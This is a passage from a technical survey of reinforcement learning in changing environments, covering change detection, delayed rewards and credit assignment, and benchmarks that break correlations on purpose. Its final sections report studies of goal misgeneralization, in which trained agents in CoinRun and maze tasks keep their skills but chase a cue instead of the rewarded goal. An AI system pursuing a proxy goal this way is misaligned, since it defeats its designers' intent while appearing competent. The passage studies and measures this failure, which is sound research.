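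*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) addresses this problem in UCRL2, an algorithm that considers every model consistent with the data, within a margin of error, and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. UCRL2's regret depends on that model's diameter, which is the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019), shows that using only a window of recent data can make this diameter very large, even if travel is always quick in the real environment.

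Their remedy, confidence widening, adds an amount η to the margin of error for the transition probabilities. Suppose the original margin lets the model move only 1% of the probability from "stays" to "crosses". Crossing then takes 100 attempts on average, even in the most favourable model. If widening lets it move 10%, crossing takes ten attempts on average. The extra optimism makes the model fit the data less closely but prevents it from treating parts of the environment as almost unreachable.

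The best window and the best η depend on the amount of change. To choose them without knowing that amount, Cheung and colleagues divide time into blocks and let a bandit algorithm pick the settings for each block, based on the rewards from earlier blocks. The regret then grows as V^(1/4) × T^(3/4), where V includes changes in the dynamics. For a variation of 10 over a million steps, this is about 56,000 before including other factors such as the diameter, well above the 21,500 for bandits.

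### What it costs to detect a change

An agent that restarts only after a change has to distinguish the change from bad luck. Suppose the success rate in A is normally 0.95 and might fall to 0.50, and the taxi has both figures. It can score each visit by taking the logarithm of the outcome's probability at the new rate divided by its probability at the old rate. A failure is ten times as likely at the new rate, so it adds 2.30, while a success is about half as likely, so it subtracts 0.64. The taxi adds up the scores and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative.

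While the rate is still 0.95, successes keep bringing the total back to zero. After the fall to 0.50, the total rises by 0.83 per visit on average. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old outcome distributions. If the taxi accepts one false alarm per 10,000 visits, it can set the alarm at ln(10,000), or about 9.2. The standard approximation for the delay is

delay ≈ ln(visits between false alarms) / KL divergence

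| Change in success rate | KL divergence | Delay with one false alarm per 10,000 visits | Delay with one per 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.50 | 0.830 | 11 visits | 17 visits |
| 0.95 to 0.90 | 0.0207 | 446 visits | 669 visits |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only half. But an agent can lose more reward to a small change than to a large one before detecting it. If the taxi loses the full size of the drop on each visit after the change, it loses about 5 in total before detecting the large drop and about 22 before detecting the small one. Rewards that arrive late lengthen both delays.

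The large drop matches the lamp example, in which the agent's average reward falls from 0.95 to 0.50 when the lamp turns to noise. The agent could therefore detect within about 11 rounds that its shortcut had failed. But it can detect this only after the failure, and restarting does not stop it from learning another shortcut in the next regime.

### Changes in actions the agent no longer tries

The delays above count visits to A. Even a sensitive test cannot detect an improvement in B while the taxi goes only to A. In the earlier example, where B rises from 0.80 to 1.00 and overtakes A's 0.95, the test would need about 41 visits to B. If the taxi goes to B on 5% of trips, that would take about 830 trips.

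More frequent checks shorten the delay but lose more reward while B is worse. If the taxi spends a share p of a million trips on checking B, it loses about 150,000p in reward. Each time B improves, the taxi loses 0.05 per trip for about 41/p trips, or 2.1/p in total. With ten improvements, each followed by a return to 0.80, the total loss is 150,000p + 21/p. The minimum is about 3,500, at p = 1.2%. This minimum grows with √(ST), the same rate as before, but choosing the right p requires a rough estimate of the number of changes.

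*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that reducing noise does not remove the need to check for changes. If B's rewards had no noise, a single visit would reveal the improvement, but the taxi would still have to make that visit. Zhang also proves that even without noise, no single policy can do as well at every amount of change as a policy tuned to that amount.

### A method that needs no advance knowledge

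Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, adapts a learner designed for a fixed environment to a changing one, without being given the number or size of the changes. It runs many copies of the learner for different lengths of time. In a block of 1,024 steps, one copy lasts for the whole block. With a typical learner, a 256-step copy starts at each of four points with probability 1/2, and a 16-step copy at each of 64 points with probability 1/8. The shortest copy scheduled at any moment chooses the action and learns from the result, while the others pause.

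A new copy has no old estimates, so it again tries actions that the long-running copy no longer takes. If one of these has improved, the new copy will earn more reward. MASTER cannot compare the two copies directly because only one can act at a time, so each copy predicts an optimistic upper limit on the reward. In a fixed environment, no copy should earn much more on average than the lowest limit so far, and the average reward should not fall far below the predictions. MASTER checks both conditions and restarts everything if either fails. Copies that run briefly can reveal large changes quickly, while longer-running copies collect enough data to reveal small ones.

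Wei and Luo derive the lower of the two rates for several kinds of bandits and for episodic MDPs. In non-episodic MDPs, the agent must also know the largest diameter or accept an extra regret of about T^(3/4).

These rates leave out constants and logarithms, which turn out to matter a great deal. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined the thresholds of the two tests. For a copy that runs n steps, the first threshold is at least

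54 (log₂T + 1) ln(T/δ) / √n

where δ is a small error probability. For T = 1,000,000, this is above 15 even if the copy runs the whole time and δ is close to 1. The average reward would thus have to exceed the predicted limit by more than 15, although rewards never exceed 1. The second threshold is a third as high, which is still out of reach. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that neither test can detect a change in fewer than 1.24 billion steps, or 143 billion for a bandit with two arms. The guarantee on regret is no better than the trivial limit T until about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps.

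They confirmed this in simulated bandits with five arms and 100,000 steps. MASTER detected no changes in any setting and did about as well as an algorithm that restarted at random on 5% of steps. Methods with dedicated change detectors had lower regret. They typically detected eight or nine of ten evenly spaced changes of moderate size. When the worst arm became the best by a small margin, one of these methods detected only about one change in ten, which is consistent with the long delays in detecting small changes.

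### Change detectors with deliberate probing

Two 2026 papers replace MASTER's tests with direct tests of the data. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DAL, which combines an ordinary bandit learner, a change detector and a schedule of forced exploration. When the detector finds a change, DAL resets the learner and clears the detector's data.

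One of its detectors, the generalized likelihood ratio test, can be used without knowing the success rates before and after the change. It splits an arm's history at every possible point. For each split, it calculates how much better two separate averages fit the data than a single one, and signals a change if the improvement exceeds a threshold. Suppose the taxi has visited A 100 times with a success rate of 0.95 when the rate drops to 0.50. With DAL's practical threshold for a million steps, and ignoring random variation, the test needs about 28 more visits to detect the change. If both rates were known, 11 would be enough.

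If the rate falls only to 0.90, the test will not normally detect the change, no matter how long the taxi waits, because the first 100 visits are too few to establish that the old rate was different. DAL's guarantee therefore assumes that changes are far enough apart and large enough to detect.

The researchers did not enforce that spacing in their experiments, which covered nine kinds of bandits over 50,000 steps. DAL outperformed the other methods under both sudden and gradual change, although its advantage narrowed when changes were frequent. In a separate test with random drift, DAL had the lowest regret when drift was slow. When drift was fast, a discounting method did better in two of three settings, but it had been given the true amount of variation and DAL had not.

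It is less clear that forced exploration explains these results. With ten actions to check, DAL's formula schedules the second round of checks about 166,000 steps after the first, so a run of 50,000 steps ends long before the second round. In experiments with a finite set of actions, the researchers also gave the detector the learner's own observations. This practical version can detect a change between checks, but mostly in actions the learner still chooses.

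*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) extends the approach to episodic MDPs. At regular intervals, it runs a probing episode in which the agent acts at random. It records the reward and next state for each combination of state, action and step, and tests each record for a change. Only the detector uses these data, so the probes do not affect learning. When it detects a change, DARLING restarts the learner and the detector, and it probes more often after each restart.

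The paper proves a lower bound on regret that grows with √(ST), and shows that DARLING matches it up to logarithmic factors when the states and actions fit in a table. One condition is that random actions reach every state with some minimum probability. If reaching a state takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, only about one probing episode in a million will reach it.

DARLING earned the most reward in ten benchmarks with 50,000 episodes each, including runs with more than 600 breaks on average. It is encouraging that it did so even though most of these tests violated the conditions of the proof. But under its formula for probing, a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode would get about 14 probing episodes before any restart, or less than one observation per combination of state, action and step. That is too little to detect anything, so the detector must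 have used other data, or much of the advantage came from the learner inside DARLING.

The same paper reports an error in Wei and Luo's proof. When Wei and Luo calculate how often copies start, they condition on an event that changes the probabilities but keep using the original ones. Gerogiannis and colleagues, who are promoting a rival method, know of no way to repair this. The problem with MASTER's thresholds does not depend on the reported error, and anyone can check it by putting numbers into the formula.

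### Recognising a regime instead of starting over

A restart discards knowledge that would be useful if an old regime returned. If the possible regimes are known in advance, the agent only has to recognise which one is active. *BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six motor commands. Each of four regimes reversed the effect of a different set of three commands, and the regime changed every 250 steps.

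BAPR uses a single policy, trained for one reference regime. After each step, a separate set of neural networks uses the robot's movement to estimate which signals its motors received. BAPR compares these estimates with the signals that each regime would have produced from the command, and combines the result with evidence from earlier steps. It then picks the most likely regime and reverses the affected commands, so that the motors receive the signals the policy originally output. It identified the correct regime on 98.55% of steps, with a median delay of three steps after a switch.

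| Controller | Average return with changing regimes |
|---|---|
| BAPR's policy without correction | 340.3 |
| SAC, with the same number of policy-training steps | 2287.1 |
| BAPR | 3297.1 |
| BAPR's policy with the true regime supplied | 3422.0 |

BAPR's average advantage over SAC was about 1,010, but it did worse than SAC in 3 of 10 training runs with different random seeds. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the advantage into two parts:

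BAPR − SAC = (true regime supplied − SAC) − (true regime supplied − BAPR)

The first part is the average gain over SAC, 1,134.9, that BAPR's policy would achieve with perfect knowledge of the regime. The second is the 124.9 it loses by identifying the regime late or wrongly. In the three unsuccessful runs, the policy scored 2.3% above SAC, 2.3% below it and 4.1% above it when given the true regime, so even perfect detection would have brought little or no gain. In the two runs with a small potential gain, identification errors reversed it. The researchers had specified in advance that BAPR should beat SAC in at least eight runs, so it failed their criterion despite its higher average.

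Accuracy also doesn't measure how much an error matters. If BAPR mistakenly reverses a command of zero, nothing happens, but if it mistakenly reverses a strong command, the motor pushes hard in the wrong direction. On Reacher, a simulated arm with two motors, combining evidence over time raised accuracy from 51% to 81% without clearly increasing the agent's return.

These results apply to a favourable case. The researchers knew exactly how each regime altered the commands, every alteration was reversible, and they used extra data labelled with the true regime to train the networks that identify it. Even if BAPR detects that something has changed, it has no correction for a worn joint or a slippery floor.

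## Delayed effects and wrongly assigned credit

A learning agent corrects its estimates by comparing what it did with what followed. If the consequences of an action arrive late, the agent may credit them to a different action. This error can occur in an environment that never changes, and it also makes real changes harder to detect and recover from.

### Four kinds of delay

Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent directs a company's taxis. If its traffic map is five minutes old, the agent has an observation delay. If drivers receive its instructions a minute late, it has an action delay. If customers pay by invoice at the end of the month, it has a reward delay. The fourth kind of delay occurs when the environment itself responds late. For example, a rude driver may drive customers away, but the company loses their business only weeks later, when they next need a taxi.

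A slow response causes no special difficulty if the state shows that the process is under way. A taxi takes time to reach the airport, but its position shows how far it has got. By contrast, nothing in the company's data shows that a customer has decided not to come back.

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) reviews evidence that delays matter in practice. In one study of a real robot, the two main obstacles to learning were delay and the choice of actions available to the robot. Simulators often hide the problem because the simulated world pauses while the agent computes. Most Atari games show 60 frames per second, so a person with a reaction time of 250 milliseconds responds about 15 frames late, while an agent in a paused game responds at once. If the agent then controls a real machine, it faces a lag that was absent from its training.

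### Adding recent actions to the state

Suppose observations always arrive d steps late. At time t the agent sees s_{t−d}, but the present state also depends on what the agent has done since. Adding those actions gives the augmented state:

x_t = (s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}, …, a_{t−1})

One step later, the oldest action drops out, the newest is added at the end, and s_{t−d+1} replaces s_{t−d} with the ordinary transition probability p(s_{t−d+1} | s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}). These changes depend only on x_t and the new action, so the process is Markov again. The same construction works for a constant action delay, and the two delays add up, so an agent whose observations arrive two steps late and whose actions take effect three steps late needs its last five actions.

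The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay. With 100 states and 4 actions, a delay of 5 steps gives 100 × 4⁵ = 102,400 augmented states, and a delay of 10 gives about 105 million. A neural network can generalize across these states, but it still has to learn what each sequence of actions leads to.

One common way to avoid this problem is to act on the old observation alone. A fixed environment then looks like a changing one to the agent, because the same observation leads to different outcomes depending on actions the agent ignores. Another is to predict the present state from the augmented state and act on the prediction. If the environment is deterministic and the prediction is perfect, the agent loses nothing by doing this.

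When observations are delayed, randomness makes some loss unavoidable. Suppose a light switches between on and off with probability 0.05 at each step, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step on which it correctly names the light's current state. If its latest observation is d steps old, its best guess is the state it saw, however much memory or training it has. That guess is right with probability (1 + 0.9^d)/2, which is 0.95 for a delay of one step, 0.80 for five and 0.56 for twenty.

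Liotet proves that a longer constant delay never raises the best achievable return, because an agent with a shorter delay can always ignore its newest observations and act as if the delay were longer. This holds only if the two processes start in the same way, and experiments can easily break that condition. Suppose the reward is an agent's speed and its only action is to accelerate. If the experiment fills the initial delay with automatic actions, the delayed agent is already moving when it takes control, so it can earn more than an agent without a delay.

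Predicting the present state can also discard useful information, even if the agent has the exact probability of every possible state. Liotet gives an example with a two-step delay where the agent has taken one of two routes. Both lead to the same two states with equal probability. On one route, the next observation will reveal which state the agent reached, while on the other the agent has to wait a step longer. An agent with the augmented state can tell the routes apart by its recent actions. It avoids committing to a choice when the next observation will reveal its state, and earns 13.75 on average. An agent that sees only the probabilities has to treat both routes alike and earns at most 12.5.

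### Credit over long gaps

A reward can also come long after the action that earned it because the task is long. Suppose an episode has 500 steps and only the last action brings a reward. Q-learning passes information back one step at a time, so only the last action's estimate changes in the first episode. In the second, the estimate for the action before it changes too, and this continues back through the episode, so the first action's estimate stays at zero for 499 episodes. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update also moves an estimate only a tenth of the way to its target, and the first action needs about 5,000 episodes to reach half its final value.

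That final value is tiny, because 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007. The agent could skip step-by-step updates and learn from whole-episode returns, which credit the first action immediately. But if every step also brings a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the discounted return has a standard deviation of about 7. The agent would then need more than a million episodes to reduce the standard error of its average return to 0.007.

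A discount factor of 0.999 would preserve 61% of the reward's weight over 500 steps. Fewer than 1,000 episodes would then reduce the standard error to the size of the effect. However, by the simulation lemma, small changes in the dynamics could reduce the policy's return by more than they would with a lower discount factor.

Another approach is to move the reward closer to its cause. *RUDDER*, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, trains a recurrent network, one that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it, to predict an episode's total reward from the events so far. Each step then receives the change in this prediction as its reward:

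new reward = prediction after the step − prediction before the step

Suppose an agent picks up a key at the start of half its episodes. With the key, it has a 0.9 probability of opening a chest 500 steps later, which gives a reward of 1. Without the key, it gets no reward. The predicted return starts at 0.45. Taking the key raises it to 0.90, so the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.45. Leaving the key lowers it to 0, so the agent receives −0.45. At the end, an agent with the key receives another 0.10 if the chest opens and −0.90 if it stays shut. In every episode, the new rewards add up to the original return minus 0.45, so without discounting they rank policies in the same order as the original rewards.

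The prediction can itself rely on a spurious correlation. Suppose the agent always walks through a red corridor before taking the key. The network may then predict 0.90 as soon as the agent enters the corridor, which leaves no reward for taking the key. If the agent later enters the corridor but leaves the key behind, the network may still predict 0.90 until the end, when the agent loses that 0.90. The total is still right, so the best policy stays the same, but the correction arrives almost 500 steps late, just as it would without redistribution.

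Many later methods also deal with rewards that arrive as a single sum. Liotet gives the example of traffic lights, where it is hard to tell how much one light contributed to congestion, so the designer rewards the average travel time at the end. Less work has addressed rewards that belong to individual actions but arrive late and without a label showing which action earned them. In 2023, Liotet knew of no reinforcement-learning work on this case beyond bandits. When rewards are labelled, a delay slows learning but does not usually affect the final policy. An agent that receives unlabelled rewards has to infer which action earned each one, and patterns in its own behaviour can mislead it.

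### How a delay creates a false correlation

Suppose an agent chooses between actions 0 and 1 at every step, and its current reward is 1 if it chose action 1 three steps ago and 0 otherwise. Its current action has no effect on its current reward. But if the agent repeats its previous action with probability 0.95, the correlation between one action and the next is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the correlation between actions three steps apart is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The current action therefore has a correlation of about 0.73 with the current reward.

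If the agent credits each reward to its latest action, it will estimate an immediate reward of 0.86 for action 1 and 0.14 for action 0. If someone set today's action from outside, today's reward would be 0.5 on average in both cases:

P(reward today | action 1 today) = 0.86

P(reward today | do(action 1 today)) = 0.50

The earlier argument that nothing confounds an agent's choice of action when it learns from its own behaviour assumes that the agent chooses its action only from the state it uses for learning. Here, the choice also depends on the previous action, which the state leaves out. The action three steps ago is a confounder, because it influences today's action through habit and today's reward through the delay. If the agent adds its last three actions to the state, it can compare cases with the same earlier action and will find that today's choice makes no difference to today's reward.

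The mistake is harmless as long as the agent keeps repeating its actions, because action 1 is the better choice. But if the agent switches actions with probability 0.95, most rewards arrive when it is choosing action 0. It will then estimate 0.86 for action 0 and 0.14 for action 1, although only action 1 earns anything.

| Lag between action and reward | Correlation of today's action with today's reward if the agent repeats 95% of the time | If it switches 95% of the time | If it acts at random |
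|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 0.73 | −0.73 | 0 |
| 4 steps | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

The sign can therefore change with the lag. If the lag grows from three steps to four while the agent keeps switching, action 1 goes from looking worse to looking better, even though its effect has not changed. A change from two steps to three turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

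An algorithm can credit the right action if it is given the correct lag. Liotet describes dSARSA, a variant of SARSA. When observations arrive late, SARSA pairs the old observation with the newest action, whereas dSARSA pairs it with the action that took effect in that state. This works only while the assumed lag is correct. If the true lag grows by one step, dSARSA credits a neighbouring action. In the example, that action has a correlation of 0.9 with the right one if the agent usually repeats its previous action, and −0.9 if it usually switches actions.

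Random actions remove the false correlation, but an agent that looks only at its latest action still can't detect the lag. It will estimate 0.5 for both actions and learn nothing. To find the lag, it has to compare each reward with several past actions. If it acts at random, only the action three steps back will correlate with the reward. If it usually repeats itself, the actions two and four steps back will have a correlation of 0.9 with the reward, so even a little noise can make the true lag hard to identify.

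### When old feedback arrives after a break

Delayed rewards also slow recovery from a structural break. In the earlier taxi example, where the success rate in district A falls from 0.95 to 0.50, suppose each reward arrives 20 trips late. For the first 20 trips after the break, the taxi still receives rewards for trips made before it, so its estimate for A stays at 0.95. With a step size of 0.01, it switches to B after 61 trips instead of 41, and its total regret rises from about 12 to 18. The change detector in that example would need about 31 visits to detect the break instead of 11.

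When the taxi switches to B, the rewards from its last 20 trips to A have not yet arrived. The taxi can credit them to A if they are labelled, but otherwise it will credit them to B. Without labels, and ignoring random variation, the first of these rewards lowers B's estimate from 0.80 to 0.797. This is below A's estimate, which is 0.798 by then, so the taxi goes back to A on its next trip.

Liotet describes a bandit method for unlabelled rewards that chooses the same arm for a long stretch, so that most of the rewards arriving come from that arm. For the taxi, this would mean staying in B for much longer than 20 trips. The method was designed for arms whose reward distributions stay the same. In a changing environment, the taxi may miss an improvement in the other district during such a long stretch.

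A comparison of two kinds of bandit problems also suggests that delay does more harm when the environment changes. When the reward distributions stay fixed, delay adds to the regret. When an adversary sets the rewards and can change them at every step, delay multiplies the regret. Feedback about an arm may then be out of date by the time it arrives.

An action delay would slow an agent's response even if it detected a change immediately. If a robot's commands take effect five steps late, its next five actions have already been chosen when the floor becomes slippery.

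If the delay itself changes, an increase is harder to handle than a decrease. An agent with five past actions in its state lacks necessary information if the delay grows to six. If the delay shrinks to three, the agent can hold back each new observation for two steps. Liotet tested this method on a simulated pendulum and four simulated robots, and the agents performed about as well at the shorter delays as at the delay used for training. However, the agent has to know the new delay, and it gains nothing from the fresher information.

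### Experiments with constant delays

Liotet compared several ways of handling a known, constant delay. He tested two versions each of SAC and TRPO, an on-policy forerunner of PPO. One version received the augmented state and the other received only the old observation. Two other agents predicted the present state. D-TRPO trained a network to encode the probabilities of the possible present states and passed that encoding to TRPO, while L2-TRPO predicted only the average present state.

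In the first task, the agents had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it, with delays of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20 steps. An upright pendulum is unstable, so acting on old information quickly leads to a fall. With delays of up to five steps, D-TRPO and L2-TRPO scored about as well as SAC without a delay. SAC with the augmented state also did very well, and its score fell less than theirs at longer delays.

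At a delay of five, D-TRPO and L2-TRPO learned faster than every other delayed agent except SAC with the augmented state. These two needed about a million more steps than undelayed TRPO to reach a similar policy. SAC with the augmented state learned faster than undelayed TRPO, so its lead over D-TRPO reflects the difference between SAC and TRPO as much as how the agents handle delay.

Liotet tested agents with a delay of five steps on four simulated robots, chosen because early tests showed that delays affected them most. SAC with the augmented state did best on three of them. On the fourth, Swimmer, the best agent was TRPO given only the old observation and none of the actions it had taken since. D-TRPO did well on every robot except Walker2d. The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay, but these results show that this need not prevent a neural network from learning,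 at least for delays of this length.

All of these tasks were deterministic. In a further test, Liotet added seven kinds of noise to the pendulum's actions, again with a delay of five. D-TRPO never did worse than L2-TRPO, and with some kinds of noise it did clearly better. This makes sense because an average can be a poor guide when outcomes are spread out. If the pendulum is equally likely to be on the left or the right, its average position is in the middle, even if the pendulum is never there.

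The thesis also develops DIDA, which trains a delayed agent to imitate an expert that has no delay. The expert chooses an action for the true present state, and the delayed agent learns to predict that action from the augmented state. After an initial phase, the delayed agent can control the environment while the expert supplies the actions to imitate. The training data then include situations caused by the delayed agent's own mistakes, which are missing from the data used in ordinary behavioural cloning. Liotet reports that DIDA achieved better final performance than numerous other methods and needed less experience. However, someone must first train a good policy for the undelayed task.

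### Learning the delay from experience

In May 2026, one research group published two methods for delays that vary at random. *DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in the simple game worlds 2D-Minecraft and MiniGrid. In one, the agent has to collect wood and stone, make sticks and an axe, and mine silver ore. Each result appears after a random number of steps. The average delay is at most 4 or 8 steps, depending on the experiment, with a standard deviation between 0.4 and 1.0 steps. The agent is not given these figures.

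In each round of learning, the agent uses a skill it already has to change one quantity, such as its supply of wood, and records what else changes over the following steps. It then fits a separate causal graph for each possible lag and estimates how probable each lag is for each effect. Finally, it trains new skills for the effects it has found and uses the successful ones for experiments in the next round. Deliberately collecting wood approximates an intervention, do(wood), so the agent relies less on coincidences in its usual behaviour. During training, it also receives a bonus for choosing subgoals with a strong and predictable influence on the future.

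On the silver task, Zhao and colleagues compared the learned delays with three alternatives in the same system, without the bonus. One added past observations and actions to the state, another used the true average delay of each effect, and the third assumed the maximum delay for every effect. The learned delays worked best in every setting. The average-delay version suffered most when delays varied widely, so an agent can have the correct average delay and still assign credit badly. The maximum-delay version did much worse when the maximum rose from 4 to 8.

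The full method also did better than five other hierarchical methods in most comparisons across the four tasks. It was slightly behind one of them, CDHRL, on a task that required making iron, with a maximum delay of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The bonus helped with the harder subgoals in the silver task, raising the agent's score from 0.83 to 0.99 on making the stone axe and from 0.93 to 0.99 on getting silver ore.

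The estimated delays were often inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the true and learned distributions for five effects at four levels of variability. The divergence was below 0.5 in 14 of the 20 cases, but for silver ore it rose from 0.08 at the lowest level to 2.06 at the highest. The agent still performed well at all four levels, so it may need only a rough estimate in these tasks.

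The method assumes there are no hidden confounders, which excludes many of the spurious correlations in earlier sections. It also assumes that effects do not build up from many small causes. It considers lags only up to a fixed maximum, and needs more computation as that maximum increases. A simplified version that considers only every fourth lag still did well with delays of up to 24 steps. It used 6 parallel processes, while considering every second lag would have needed 12.

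The group's other method, CausalDreamer, is for continuous control (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*). It trains the agent inside a learned model of the environment. At each step, a small network assigns weights to several recent actions, and the model treats their weighted average as the action now taking effect. If the last three actions were +1, −1 and +1, with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is −0.6. A penalty encourages the network to concentrate the weight on a few actions.

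Zhao and colleagues tested CausalDreamer on eight simulated control tasks, with each observation delayed by a random one to five steps. They compared it with SAC, DreamerV3, which also learns inside a model, and CWM, which learns an explicit causal graph. They report the results only as learning curves, averaged over five runs. All four methods did worse than without delays. CausalDreamer performed best overall and lost the least, with DreamerV3 second.

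It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from the way CausalDreamer handles delays, since it was also slightly ahead on most tasks without any delay. None of the other three methods had a dedicated mechanism for delays, and the comparison did not include SAC with the augmented state, which did very well in Liotet's experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of other parts of their model, but not of the weights on past actions. The problem from the lag example also applies to those weights, because neighbouring actions are similar when a robot moves smoothly, so several lags may fit the data almost equally well.

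Zhao and colleagues also reused the learned model on a new task with the same simulated body, for example going from standing to running. The agent generally learned faster than it did from scratch. These tests changed the reward but not the body's dynamics. Neither of the group's two studies tested a trained agent after the distribution of delays changed. If a delay grew longer than the span of recent actions that CausalDreamer considers, the model could no longer credit the action responsible for the effect.

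## Benchmarks that break a correlation on purpose

Researchers cannot tell from a high training score which correlations an agent relies on, so they train it in an environment where a cue and the goal coincide, then separate the two and watch what it does. The CartPole study did this by adding signals, but many games already contain suitable coincidences, such as a coin that is always at the end of the level or an opponent that always follows the ball.

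### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

An agent may score badly after the correlation is broken because it can no longer act sensibly in the new conditions, or because it still acts skilfully but pursues something other than what earned it reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure goal misgeneralization. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about much worse outcomes.

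Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of the agent's path. Either the agent was pursuing some reward, averaged over the rewards it might have been pursuing, or it was following a fixed rule without any goal, averaged over possible rules. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward but the first explanation makes its path more likely.

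They tried this in a small maze where the start and goal stayed in the same places during training. After the goal moved, one policy still walked to the goal's old location, and its path was millions of times more likely under the goal-directed explanation. Another policy had memorized its route and moved at random when started elsewhere. Its path was about 14 times more likely under the explanation without a goal.

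This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers use simpler checks there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) scores the agent twice, once by the real reward and once by an imaginary reward for following the cue. An agent that scores low on the real reward and high on the imaginary one has kept its skill but is using it to follow the cue.

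### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes.

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

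An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, describes an agent that got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated their own baseline by making the coin invisible and counting how often agents still touched it. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than in this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

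To test whether the agents were heading for the wall or just moving right, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. PPO also trains a value network, which estimates future reward but does not choose actions. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different cues from the same experience.

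The failure became much rarer when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and rarer still when more levels did. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each training level. The agent then collected coins anywhere in a level, including the first 80%, where it had never seen one during training.

Neither figure is a general threshold. In another test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

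Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained PPO agents to find cheese, and varied from 0.001% to 10% the share of training levels that separated the cheese from its usual cue. When the cheese was usually in a corner, agents kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. When it was usually on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to stop agents from going to the dish instead.

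A few such levels may not be enough to stop an agent from relying on the cue. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels separate the cue from the goal, an agent that always follows the cue loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return can therefore produce an agent that follows the cue on every level.

### Making Atari games easier

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) modifies Atari games by overwriting values in a game's memory while it runs, because the source code is not public. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, some memory cells hold the cars' colours and others control their movement, so a short script can make every car black or stop the traffic.

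HackAtari began with 50 variations of 16 games and grew to more than 224 variations of 33 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the variations as simplifications, changes that should not lower a person's score. An agent that fails at a harder version of a game may just not be good enough, but one that fails at an easier version may have been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

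Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game and could not learn during the test. The agents used DQN, three of its descendants (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. The table gives some of the scores, first in the original game and then in the variation. Each score is the mean of the middle half of the results.

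| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, all blocks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
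| Seaquest, enemies removed | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |

Every algorithm did worse on average in the variations. IMPALA still averaged above expert human level, but its performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested on people. Some changes did little harm. The confidence intervals overlap for PPO and IMPALA in Space Invaders and for all three algorithms in Breakout with red blocks.

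A drop in score does not always mean the agent relied on a shortcut. In Seaquest, agents earn points mainly by shooting enemies, so removing the enemies also removes most of the reward. Delfosse and colleagues found a similar problem in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey and can earn points by punching monkeys on the way. Without monkeys or falling coconuts, PPO's score fell from 1,838 to 0.

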